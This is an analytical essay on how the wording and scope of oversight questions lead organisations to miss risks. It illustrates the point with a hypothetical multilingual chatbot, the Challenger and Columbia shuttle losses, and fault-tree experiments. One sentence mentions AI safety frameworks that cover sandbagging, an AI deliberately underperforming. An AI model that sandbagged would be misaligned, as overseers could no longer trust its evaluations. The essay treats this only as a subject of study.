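# How the questions institutions ask determine which AI risks get noticed

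## What oversight documents ask and what they leave out

Organisations that build, buy or regulate artificial intelligence check it mainly through documents. A developer lists the risks of a new system, publishes a description of its tests, pays an auditor to examine it, or writes an argument that it is safe enough to release. Producing this paperwork means answering questions, even when the page shows only headings and boxes. An oversight question is any question that a reviewer, regulator or developer must answer about a system as part of checking it. A blind spot is a risk that an organisation misses because of the way it looks for risks, although it had the evidence or could have gathered it.

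### One chatbot, four documents

A hypothetical chatbot with web search is sold across Europe, and people use it for many things, including asking whether they can take two medicines together. When two drugs interact dangerously, it nearly always passes on the warning in English but often leaves it out in Polish.

The company keeps a risk register, which is a list of identified risks, usually with a likelihood, severity and owner for each. Staff fill it in during development and revise it occasionally. For each hazard, meaning a condition that can lead to harm, they answer how likely it is and how bad the result would be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a scheme that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability (how hard the hazard is to detect or control) into a score from 1 to 64. If each factor runs from 1 to 4, as the maximum suggests, a hazard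 that is unlikely (2), grave (4) and easy to spot (1) scores 8. A longer version of the formula includes speed of onset, so a harm that builds up slowly scores lower than an otherwise equal one that happens at once. The chatbot's register may well have a row for "wrong medical advice" but probably not for "wrong medical advice in Polish", and leaving a hazard out is worse than giving it a low score because it then has no score at all.

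At release, the developer publishes a model card, a short standard document that describes a model's uses, tests and limits. Major releases often come with a longer version, the system card. In *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025) break documents of this kind into 217 fields and define each by the specific question it addresses about the model. The chatbot's card might report a high score on a medical exam, in English, for the model without its search tool. Even if the score is accurate, a Polish pharmacist could not learn from it how well the chatbot answers questions in Polish with the search tool on.

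An outside auditor then works from an audit template, which sets out the measurements and statements an audit must contain. The European Union has one for the largest platforms and search engines under its Digital Services Act (DSA). The rules in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024) require an independent audit at least once a year, alongside the company's own yearly risk assessment. According to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, auditors must use the template, justify their findings and give an overall opinion on compliance. An auditor could plausibly give the chatbot a good opinion if the company had assessed and reduced the risks it knew of and neither party had thought of missing warnings in Polish.

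Last, the company might write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain that the developer usually writes the case before a major decision such as a release, an independent party reviews it, and a board or a regulator decides. The case has objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for the arguments, and a scope within which the case holds. In their illustrative sketch, risk becomes unacceptable when the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people reaches one in ten million. A chatbot that harms Polish patients one at a time may never cause such an event. Buhl and colleagues chose to concentrate on catastrophic risk and accept that safety cases could serve for other risks too. But a developer who copied their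 objective unchanged could make a flawless argument that the chatbot meets it and still leave the fault that harms patients unfixed.

### A question as a set of possible answers

So the company could defend all four documents as accurate. A precise definition of a question helps explain how accurate answers can leave out a fault. In 1973, the philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed that a question's meaning is the set of propositions that count as possible answers to it. *Questions*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes how later theorists developed this idea. In one version, the answers exclude one another and together cover every possibility, so a question divides all the ways the world might be into separate cells.

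Suppose the auditor must answer whether the chatbot gives a dangerous reply to at most 3% of test questions about medicines. If *r* is that share, the question is the set {*r* ≤ 3%, *r* > 3%}. The test has 900 questions in English and 100 in Polish. In one possible world, the chatbot fails on 19 of the English questions and 2 of the Polish ones. In another, it fails on 9 and 12. Both worlds have 21 failures in 1,000, so *r* is 2.1% in both and both are in the "yes" cell. A reader who has only that answer cannot tell which world they are in. Some of the theorists in the encyclopedia entry model a question as a relation of indifference, which links any two worlds whose difference is not at issue. People who write forms create such a relation, usually without noticing. Here, by pooling the languages, they treat the difference between 2 and 12 Polish failures as not at issue.

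Questions also contain assumptions. "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" presupposes that the meeting took place. Someone who replies that it didn't is giving a *corrective answer*, which most theorists do not count as a direct answer. "Which of the five listed hazards is the chatbot's worst?" also presupposes that the worst hazard is on the list. A reviewer who believes it is missing can only give a corrective answer, which can't be recorded on a form with only five boxes.

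A standard objection to Hamblin is that he did not specify what makes something a possible answer. Asked who is coming for dinner, someone might say "Paul is coming", "only Paul and Nina are coming" or "I don't know". His theory counts only the first as an answer, and according to the entry it is unclear why. This is a real gap for ordinary talk, but it matters less for forms, because whoever designed the template has already decided which answers count. A newer approach, inquisitive semantics, counts any statement that resolves the issue, including one with more detail than the question needs. On that view, "yes, 2.1%, though 12% in Polish" is an answer, and a conscientious auditor could write it in the margin. The theory therefore supports the fairly modest conclusion that a form recording only the "yes" loses the rest, which people in the company may still know.

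### The parts of an oversight question

Before anyone can answer an oversight question, someone has to decide seven things: what to examine, which harms to list, what to measure, what result counts as a pass, who answers, when, and who bears the burden of proof. Each row of the table changes one of these for the chatbot and keeps the other six the same. Before any changes, the chatbot passes with 2.1%. All the figures are invented.

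| Part | At the start | Changed to | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object examined | Chatbot with search on | Chatbot with search off | 60 failures in 1,000: 6%, fails |
| Harms listed | Dangerous advice on medicines | Hate speech and privacy leaks | No finding about medicines |
| Measure | Average over all questions | Worst rate in any language | 12% in Polish, fails |
| Passing line | 3% | 2% | 2.1%, fails |
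| Respondent | Developer's staff | Pharmacists, who reject 14 more replies | 3.5%, fails |
| Moment | Before release | Six months later, when 40% of questions come in Polish | 5.4%, fails |
| Burden of proof | Reviewer must show danger | Developer must show safety in each language | No clearance for Maltese, which nobody tested |

The 5.4% is 0.6 × 1% plus 0.4 × 12%. The chatbot is no worse than before, but its users have changed. These illustrative numbers make the verdict change with every row. In real reviews, the verdict changes less easily, and a stricter measure will often confirm the result. The evidence on how much each part matters in practice is uneven.

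*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes several ways to list possible harms. Analysts can ask "what if" questions, work backwards from an imagined accident to its causes, or break a system into its elements and look for the ways each can fail. The paper also finds that many leading companies' safety frameworks concentrate on a model's capabilities, such as helping with chemical or biological weapons, and on tendencies such as sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The chatbot's fault might come from how the company connected the model to its search tool. European guidance names this kind of configuration as a source of risk, but it gets less attention in the companies' own frameworks.

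How thoroughly a model's social impacts are reported seems to depend a good deal on who does the reporting. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 sources from after release, most of them by outsiders. They looked for seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental cost, and scored each from 0 (no evaluation reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result). Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' 2.64. The comparison is probably biased in the outsiders' favour, because the researchers found outside studies by searching for each subject. This left out outsiders who tested nothing, while developers who tested nothing scored zero. Outsiders also cannot fully replace developers' reporting, since only the developer can report with authority on its costs, data or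 labour.

Even an outside evaluator may depend on the company it evaluates. The DSA's audit rules on EUR-Lex define the auditing organisation as one that the audited provider has contracted. Readers of AI evaluations seldom get enough information to judge such ties. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) graded 20 evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on how fully they covered each part of the process. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators examined, 0.35 for their access to the system, and 0.15 for integrity, which includes how the company chose and paid them.

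Buhl and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developer, so a system counts as unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. This helps only to the extent that reviewers can reject bad arguments. Buhl and colleagues also report the criticism that safety cases give false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and hard to review. Practitioners mostly think safety cases work, but there is little empirical evidence either way.

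### Four ways to miss a risk

Sometimes nobody asks about an issue. Reuel and colleagues found that only about 8% of developers' reports covered the working conditions of people who prepare data and moderate content, and outsiders hardly covered these conditions either. Psychologists have tested whether readers notice gaps like this, using deliberately incomplete diagrams of how a system can fail.

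Sometimes the question is too narrow, as with the pooled 2.1% that hides the 12%.

In other cases, people get the answer but discount it. A pharmacist in Kraków complains, a clerk logs the complaint, and a manager files it under translation problems. *Uncomfortable knowledge*, a paper on science and environmental policy, names four strategies institutions use to keep out unwelcome facts: denial, dismissal, diversion and displacement. It argues that institutions exclude much of what they know because they need a simplified, consistent picture of the world in order to act. Sociologists have explained the Challenger launch in similar terms. Rewording the question does little good in such cases, because the company already has the answer.

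Finally, the system or part of it may be exempt. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, reports that the designation came on 31 August 2026 and that ChatGPT has until the end of November to comply. The European Commission designated it as a very large online search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the duties to assess risks and submit to audits fall on ChatGPT's search function, whose 159.1 million users are only a fraction of the total. ChatGPT may or may not search the web when asked about two medicines, and the Commission's supervision will have to settle, among other things, how far the duties reach beyond search.

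These blind spots differ from hidden risks and from risks nobody could have foreseen. *Agnotology* (Proctor and Schiebinger, 2008), a volume on how ignorance comes about, distinguishes three kinds of ignorance. The first is a native state, which research has not yet reached. The second comes from selective attention, since "inquiry is always selective" and studying one thing means neglecting another. The third is produced deliberately, and its model case is the tobacco industry's campaign to keep the dangers of smoking "unproven". Blind spots belong to the second kind. If the two drugs interact in a way that no scientist has yet discovered, the ignorance is of the first kind, and the chatbot's silence is not an oversight failure. A manager who has seen the 12% and deletes it is concealing a risk, which produces the third kind.

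Deliberate and inadvertent neglect can overlap. European ships brought quinine home from the colonies but left behind the plants that women there used to end pregnancies, and the volume suggests that both kinds of neglect were involved. Classifying a case usually requires finding out who knew what, and when.

### The rival explanation

The cases from Challenger onwards all bear on the claim that the wording, scope and measures of oversight questions independently affect which failures people notice. A serious rival explanation is that incentives and power decide what an organisation notices, and its questions merely reflect them. If so, the chatbot's test pools the languages because a separate Polish figure would delay the launch, and rewriting the test would leave the underlying incentive in place.

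In *The logic of strategic ignorance*, McGoey (2012) argues that ignorance can be an asset that institutions use to deny liability after a crisis. She examines the licensing of Ketek, an antibiotic linked to liver failure, in the United States, where doctors, regulators and the manufacturer often competed to claim they knew the least. Neither her account nor the rival view requires a single culprit. In *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations*, Alvesson (2022) studies organisations where people pass over cues that might make them think harder, even though no single elite intends the ignorance.

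The AI industry provides some evidence for the rival explanation. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Developers used to report environmental costs fairly consistently, but such reporting fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. They still knew how to measure electricity use, and an interviewee attributed the drop to companies' fear of looking bad. On privacy and labour, though, Reuel and colleagues blame a lack of reliable methods, which leaves even willing developers without a good question to answer. The study relies on ten interviews and on what developers published, so it cannot show what they noticed but did not disclose.

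In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues also suspect commercial motives. They collected 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities, and found that the companies increasingly study models before release. Only 4% of the corporate papers dealt with high-stakes problems of systems in use, such as those involving medicine or misinformation, compared with 6% of the university papers. A profit motive can't be the whole explanation, because academics, who have no product to sell, neglected these problems almost as much. Strauss and colleagues point out that academics lack access to data on deployed systems, which may account for their neglect.

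The phrase "if regulation forces us" implies both that incentives dominate and that a compulsory question can change what a company looks at. The effects of incentives and questions are easiest to distinguish when one changes and the other doesn't. If people with nothing to gain still overlook what a list omits, or if a reworded question reveals a fault while everyone's interests remain the same, the question has some effect of its own. If companies respond to each new question by redrawing its scope until the awkward answer is excluded, incentives are the better explanation.

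## Challenger: how a known fault came to be accepted

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in the right-hand booster rocket. Engineers had known for more than eight years that these joints opened under pressure, and had repeatedly found damage to the rubber seals inside them. Before every launch, they and their managers met to decide whether the boosters were fit to fly, and every time they discounted this evidence and decided that they were. Challenger is a hard case for the claim that questions matter, because NASA, the American space agency, was under pressure to launch, and that pressure alone might explain what happened.

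### The seals

Each booster was a stack of steel cylinders full of solid fuel. Each joint between cylinders, called a field joint, had two rubber O-rings behind a layer of putty. At ignition, gas pressure was supposed to push the first ring into the gap and seal it, with the second ring as a backup. A similar joint held the nozzle. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

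In 1977, Thiokol tested a booster case by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. The two sides of the joint bent apart, although the design calculations had predicted that they would close. Thiokol's engineers did not expect this to cause significant problems. But Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". He drafted two more memos, in 1978 and 1979, and the Commission found no reply to either.

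Hot gas first damaged an O-ring in flight in November 1981, on the shuttle's second mission, when it eroded a field-joint ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. Nobody raised the damage at the next mission's review or entered it in Marshall's problem-tracking system. It remained the deepest erosion in any field joint until Challenger.

By late 1982, further tests had convinced Marshall's managers that the second ring might not seal once the joint had bent. They changed the joint's classification from 1R to 1. Both codes meant that a failure could destroy the shuttle, and the R stood for redundancy, or a working backup. Programme rules required a backup, so headquarters signed a waiver. Several managers later told the Commission that, even after the change, they had believed the backup would work in all but extreme cases. In February 1985, more than two years after Marshall had removed the R, a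 chart for headquarters still listed the seals' "redundancy" as one reason to fly.

### How experience widened

The reviews before each launch started with the contractor and went up through Marshall to headquarters. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, told the Rogers Commission that reviewers had to establish whether the latest observation of seal damage "is within our experience base" and whether earlier tests and analysis still held. An appendix by the Commission gives the depth of damage on each flight and the wording reviewers used afterwards. The table shows the nozzle joint, where damage was most frequent, on seven of these flights.

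| Flight | Launched | Deepest nozzle erosion (inches) | Previous record | Wording at later reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41-B | February 1984 | 0.039 | None | "acceptable" |
| 41-D | August 1984 | 0.046 | 0.039 | "allowable" |
| 51-D | April 1985 | 0.068 | 0.046 | No mention found |
| 51-B | April 1985 | 0.171 | 0.068 | "closed" |
| 51-I | August 1985 | 0.064 | 0.171 | "within experience base" |
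| 61-A | October 1985 | 0.075 | 0.171 | "Within previously accepted experience" |
| 61-B | November 1985 | 0.039 | 0.171 | "No 61-B flight anomalies" |

Damage on the latest flight is within experience if it is no greater than the worst damage on any earlier flight. If it is greater, someone explains it, the shuttle flies again, and that damage becomes the new limit. The limit can therefore rise but never fall. The 0.075 inches of damage in October 1985 would have been a record at any time before flight 51-B in April, but by November reviewers could truthfully call it normal.

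Engineers relied on calculations and tests as well as precedent. Thiokol calculated that a hot jet could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring, and showed in the laboratory that a ring missing 0.095 inches would still seal at three times the motor's pressure. That left a margin of about 5%. Then 51-B's nozzle ring lost 0.171 inches. Mulloy explained that the calculation assumed the ring had sealed, but this one never had, and a leak test at 100 pounds per square inch had missed the bad seal. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to him that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle, it should have been suspect for the field joints too. After 51-B, Marshall imposed a launch constraint, which reviewers had to address before each flight, and Mulloy waived it six times in a row.

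Thiokol's remedy was to raise the leak-test pressure to 200 psi. But the test blew holes in the putty, and jets of hot gas came through them and burned the rings. The share of flights with nozzle-seal damage had already risen from 12% to 56% after an earlier increase in test pressure, and it reached 88% at 200 psi. Witnesses from both organisations admitted they had known of the connection. They kept the higher pressure because it showed more reliably whether the ring could seal.

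Erosion in the field joints never got deeper than the 1981 figure, so by that measure every flight stayed within the experience base, but the kind of damage changed. In January 1985, after a launch with the seals at 53°F, inspectors found that hot gas had blown past the first ring of a field joint and heated the second. The deepest cut was 0.038 inches, which was unremarkable. In an 18-page briefing in February, Thiokol mentioned that cold made such leaks more likely. Nine days later, headquarters received a one-page version that left out temperature.

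Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager, later found that the booster project had not classed erosion as an anomaly, so nobody logged it in the system that would have brought it to him flight by flight. In December 1985, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the seal problem while its own engineers were still trying to solve it. Brian Russell, who drafted the request, told the Commission he did so "because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he had rejected the idea, but staff mistakenly entered the problem as closed five days before Challenger flew.

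### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters predicted overnight temperatures in the twenties Fahrenheit. By 8.45 p.m., Thiokol's engineers in Utah were on a conference call with NASA managers at Marshall and at the launch site in Florida. The Rogers Commission reconstructed the call from testimony.

Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, argued that cold rings would respond too slowly, like a brick pushed into a crack instead of a sponge. When someone asked him to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. He did have bench tests from 1985 that measured whether a squeezed ring kept touching the metal as the gap opened. At 100°F the ring never lost contact, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. The trend supported his argument. But the joint had to seal within a fraction of a second, so the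 75°F result, taken literally, also implied trouble on warm days, when shuttles had returned safely.

Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F, the lowest seal temperature on any previous flight. Mulloy objected that the launch rules set no limit on joint temperature and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's staff left the line to confer. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing until they saw nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. After half an hour, Thiokol returned to the line, called the evidence inconclusive and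 recommended launching.

Lund told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Inconclusive evidence stops a launch if the contractor must show that it is safe, but lets it go ahead if the contractor must show that it is unsafe. The physicist Richard Feynman, another commissioner, pointed out that Boisjoly could never have proved that the seals would fail, since five of Challenger's six field joints held.

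Hardy and Mulloy remembered the call differently. Hardy thought the questioning was no tougher than usual, and nobody on the line objected when a NASA manager invited dissent from Thiokol's final recommendation. Mulloy denied having told Thiokol to reconsider, and cited two laboratory tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F. Thiokol's 53°F limit was also open to attack because the company had fired a test motor at 40°F. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative in Florida, understood why NASA disputed the limit, but not why it would accept a launch below 40°F. He doubted that every part of the motor had qualified even at 40°F. Flaws in Thiokol's limit were not evidence that the seals would work at the temperature expected in the morning.

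People's reports to their superiors that night depended heavily on the written launch rules. At about 11.30 p.m., Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about rough seas where ships would recover the boosters, because the rules covered recovery weather. He did not mention the seals. He later explained that the cold broke no launch rule, so he considered the matter settled at his level. Next morning, inspectors measured surface temperatures of about 25°F on the left booster and 8°F near the lower end of the right booster, the one that later failed. They did not report these readings because there was no limit on surface temperature. The Rogers Commission was surprised that nobody had thought to invite a safety specialist to the conference call.

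### The flights missing from the plot

During the call, someone objected that gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to explain much. The Rogers Commission later used two plots to show the flaw in this reasoning.

One plot shows only the seven flights with damage to field-joint seals. Their temperatures were 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, with no obvious pattern. The other plot adds the flights without damage, all at 66°F or above. The Commission counted damage on three of 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, and on all four at 63°F or colder. One of the 20 lost its boosters at sea, so the count for warmer flights should be three of 19.

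The managers needed to know how often seals were damaged in cold weather, so they had to count the undamaged flights as well as the damaged ones. A list of damaged flights shows only how cold it was when damage occurred. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of 23 flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is C(7,4)/C(23,4), or 35/8,855, about 1 in 250. This somewhat overstates the case for a temperature effect, because the dividing line at 65°F comes from looking at the results.

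Higher leak-test pressure, rather than cold, might explain the damage, because all four cold flights came after NASA had raised the test pressure in the field joints to 200 psi. We can check this with the Commission's flight records by comparing only the flights after that change. We can also check whether the result changes when nozzle damage is counted.

| Comparison | 63°F or colder | 66°F or warmer |
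|---|---|---|
| Field joints, all recovered boosters | 4 of 4 damaged | 3 of 19 damaged |
| Field joints, leak test at 200 only | 4 of 4 damaged | 2 of 11 damaged |
| Field or nozzle joints, all recovered boosters | 4 of 4 damaged | 10 of 19 damaged |

The pattern holds when only flights with the same leak test are compared, and the probability of it arising by chance is about 1 in 90. When nozzle joints are included, that probability rises to about 1 in 9. Anyone who pooled the two kinds of joint, as the chatbot's auditor pooled English and Polish, could reasonably have missed the pattern.

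The full plot would have shown that damage was almost certain and that its severity was unknown. It would not have predicted a disaster, because all four cold flights had returned safely and Challenger's joints, at an estimated 31°F, were 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight.

The Commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had carried out this analysis. Thiokol's engineers badly wanted evidence against launching, and the temperatures of the undamaged flights would have given them some, so pressure from above cannot easily explain why they didn't use it. They seem to have overlooked those flights because everyone was discussing damage.

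### Turner, Vaughan and Power

The British sociologist Barry Turner described histories like this before the shuttle first flew. In a 1976 article and in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he argued that disasters have an incubation period, during which events that contradict accepted beliefs about a hazard accumulate because people overlook or misread them. The period ends with an event that nobody can misread. One of his cases was Aberfan, where a tip of colliery waste slid onto a Welsh school in 1966. The eight years from the water test to the launch fit his description well if the emphasis is on misreading, since many people noticed the problem with the seals. The theory's weakness is that almost any accident will appear to have incubated, because investigators work backwards from the disaster and seldom study similar warnings that came to nothing.

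In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996), the American sociologist Diane Vaughan explains how the misreading can happen among competent people who follow the rules. Engineers meet a sign of danger, analyse it, find a reason to accept it and record the decision, which then serves as a precedent for the next one. She calls this the normalisation of deviance. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), which includes a chapter by Vaughan, says that as a result, what was once anomalous "incrementally became redefined as normal". Vaughan's other main concept, structural secrecy, is the way an organisation's layers and procedures keep information from people who need it, without anyone intending to hide it. The reduction of 18 pages to one is a good example.

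The British accounting professor Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors increasingly examine an organisation's systems of control instead of the work those systems are meant to control, and that the result is often comfort more than knowledge. The paperwork from Challenger's final weeks fits this argument. Thiokol and Marshall certified the boosters, and the Rogers Commission found no mention of the O-ring problems in "several inches of paper" from the readiness reviews. The argument explains 1984 and 1985 less well, because reviewers then examined the engineering directly, debating gas jets, erosion depths and test rigs at length. It fits the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in 2006 better than it fits Challenger.

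### Pressure, power and hindsight

Many people drew the simpler conclusion that managers knew the danger and gambled. The Commission found that Thiokol's management reversed itself "to accommodate a major customer". Thiokol had reason to be nervous, since Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that NASA might give the contract to a competitor. The House Committee on Science and Technology, in its own investigation, blamed pressure from NASA's goal of 24 flights a year. Two NASA officials also said headquarters had approved the 1983 waiver so the next flight could go ahead, though the man who signed it denied this.

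Vaughan began with the same suspicion. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the Commission's report seemed to show "amoral, calculating managers". She changed her mind after reading the documents in the National Archives, concluding that commissioners had misunderstood NASA's technical language and that managers had followed their procedures. "Launch constraint" may have been one of the misunderstood terms, since it sounds like a ban but to Mulloy meant an item that reviewers had to address.

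Events on 27 January, the day before the accident, give her some support. Shortly after noon, managers called off that day's launch because of crosswinds. They were under much the same pressure at noon as at midnight, but wind, unlike cold seals, was a recognised reason to stop. The comparison is imperfect, because waiting for the wind delayed the launch by a day, while Mulloy feared that a 53°F limit might ground the shuttle until April.

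Charles Perrow, the sociologist who wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984), thought that Vaughan attributed too much to culture and too little to power. In a 1999 afterword, he described the case as one of managers overriding engineers. The half-hour at Thiokol fits his view, because four managers made the final decision and nobody polled the engineers. Vaughan argues that power had its effect earlier. In her chapter on the "culture of production," she writes that budgets and schedules had already shaped what both engineers and managers considered normal, so nobody had to order them to take risks.

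Both are probably right about different periods. In 1984, Thiokol's own engineers helped justify flying with erosion. In July 1985, Boisjoly described the "mistakenly accepted position" as flying "without fear of failure", an insider's description of normalisation. But Ray had never accepted the joint, and by late 1985 Bob Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, thought the company should stop shipping motors. They never came to see the fault as normal, but they lacked the authority to act on their concerns.

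Hindsight makes all these accounts look more certain than they are. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of obscure historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those who knew the ending rated it as more likely than the others did, and were mostly unaware that the knowledge had influenced them. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, says the Commission found that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous, and hindsight most distorts the judgment that they should have known.

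Vaughan tries to avoid hindsight by reconstructing how each warning looked at the time. She argues that the signals were mixed, weak or routine. Two flights without seal damage followed the damage of August 1984. The cold launch of January 1985 came after what Thiokol called the worst temperature change in Florida's history, so a repeat seemed unlikely. By that autumn, most flights came back with damage, and it no longer surprised anyone. Her argument is strong for most of the history but weaker for the night before the Challenger launch. By then the people on the teleconference had already identified temperature as the issue, and they could have checked the other flights without knowing what would happen.

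### What Columbia added

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The damage destroyed the shuttle on its return on 1 February, killing all seven crew members. Foam had struck shuttles before. While Columbia was in orbit, a flight director e-mailed the crew that "we have seen this same phenomenon on several other flights" and that there was no concern for re-entry.

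The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the burden of proof had again fallen on the people who were worried. Engineers wanted photographs of the shuttle's wing while it was in orbit. A manager told them they had to show a "mandatory need", a term most of them could not define when the Board asked. They had to prove that need with an analysis they could not do properly without the photographs. Lacking the photographs, they applied a model to debris 400 times larger than the standard piece in its database. They reported that the model showed no threat to the flight, but stressed how uncertain this result was. The engineers said that managers heard the conclusion but not the uncertainty.

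The Board judged NASA's management practices to be "as much a cause" of the Columbia accident as the foam, and linked them to budgets, politics and the agency's history. Most of the people had changed since Challenger, so the recurrence makes it hard to blame the earlier accident on a few individuals. It does not show whether the questions NASA asked or its incentives were responsible, because both had persisted. The Board's agreement with Vaughan is weaker confirmation than it appears, since NASA notes that she largely wrote the chapter of the Board's report that compares the two accidents. The e-mails and logs from the Columbia mission are better evidence, because people wrote them before anyone knew how it would end.

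## Fault-tree experiments: what people miss when a list is incomplete

Thiokol's engineers overlooked the undamaged flights while their company was under pressure to please NASA. Psychologists can remove that kind of pressure by giving similar people the same problem, changing only the list they see, and comparing their answers. The best-known experiment of this kind used a fault tree of reasons a car might not start.

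### How a fault tree works

A fault tree starts with a failure at the top and works down to the events that could cause it. According to the University of Idaho's *Fault trees*, Bell Laboratories introduced the method, which connects events with simple logic. At an OR gate, any one of the causes is enough to produce the event above. If three independent faults each stop a car from starting on 1% of mornings, the car fails to start on about 3% of mornings (1 − 0.99³). At an AND gate, all the causes must occur together. If a joint leaks only when two rings both fail, and each ring fails independently in 1 of 100 launches, the joint leaks in 1 of 10,000.

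Leaving a cause off an OR gate in effect gives it a probability of zero. If one of the three car faults is left out, the calculated risk drops to about 2%, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake.

NASA made little use of such calculations before Challenger. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) explains that an early one produced an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged the agency from doing more. It relied instead on qualitative methods, such as listing how each part could fail and what would happen if it did. This supports the view that incentives decide what an organisation looks at, since NASA stopped asking a question after getting an unwelcome answer.

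### A car that will not start

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published their fault-tree experiments in 1978 and described them again in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). Their full tree had six named branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief. These branches listed more specific causes, such as a weak battery or faulty spark plugs. A seventh branch read "all other problems".

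Ninety-three college students saw the full tree. Another 29 saw one without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. Each student estimated how many of every 100 failures to start belonged to each branch, counting only failures that delayed a trip by at least a minute. The instructions warned them that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

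Students with the full tree attributed 19.5 failures to the starting system, 14.4 to ignition, 5.1 to mischief and 7.8 to other problems. Removing the first three branches should have raised "other" to 46.8, because their failures would then belong there, but students who saw the shortened tree answered 14.

| Who answered | Branches removed | "Other" in full tree | "Other" should become | Actual answer |
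|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8 | 46.8 | 14.0 |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8 | 61.1 | 22.7 |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0 | 44.1 | 21.5 |

The students in the first row answered almost exactly as if the missing causes did not exist. In the full tree, battery, fuel, engine and "other" account for 61.1 failures in 100. Scaling these four up proportionally to total 100 gives 43.2, 31.6, 12.4 and 12.8. The students' answers were 43.2, 30.9, 11.6 and 14.0.

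The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, which seems a little harsh. The mechanics moved 15.5 of the 38.1 points they should have moved to "other", or 41%, while students with the same tree moved 16%. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the short one, too few to tell how much their experience helped.

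A second study produced the same result. People who saw a shortened tree also thought starting failures of all kinds were less likely. Removing large sections of the tree had little effect on how complete people thought it was, so asking a reviewer to confirm that a list is complete looks like a weak safeguard.

The "should become" figures come from people who saw the full tree, not from repair records, so all the groups may have been wrong about car failures. The experiment tests whether people are consistent. Similar groups gave incompatible answers about the same failures, and the only difference between them was the diagram they saw.

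### One branch or two

The 1978 paper also reported that people gave a branch more importance when they saw it split into two branches that together covered the same causes. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* proposes that this happens because people start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little for what they know.

Suppose the chatbot company's risk list has four rows, and staff must judge what share of future incidents each risk will cause. Each estimate falls halfway between an equal share and the share the evidence supports. Then someone splits "wrong medical advice" into "wrong dose" and "missed interaction", each supported by half the evidence. The figures are invented.

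| Risk | Share supported by evidence | Judged with four rows | Judged with five rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong medical advice | 30% | 27.5% | 35% (two rows of 17.5%) |
| Privacy leaks | 30% | 27.5% | 25% |
| Hate speech | 20% | 22.5% | 20% |
| All other problems | 20% | 22.5% | 20% |

With four rows, the equal share is 25%, so medical advice gets half of 25 plus half of 30, or 27.5%. When medical advice is split into two rows, the equal share falls to 20%, and each medical row gets half of 20 plus half of 15, or 17.5%, for a total of 35%. If the company divides 100 hours of testing in these proportions, medical advice gains 7.5 hours even though nobody has learned anything new about it.

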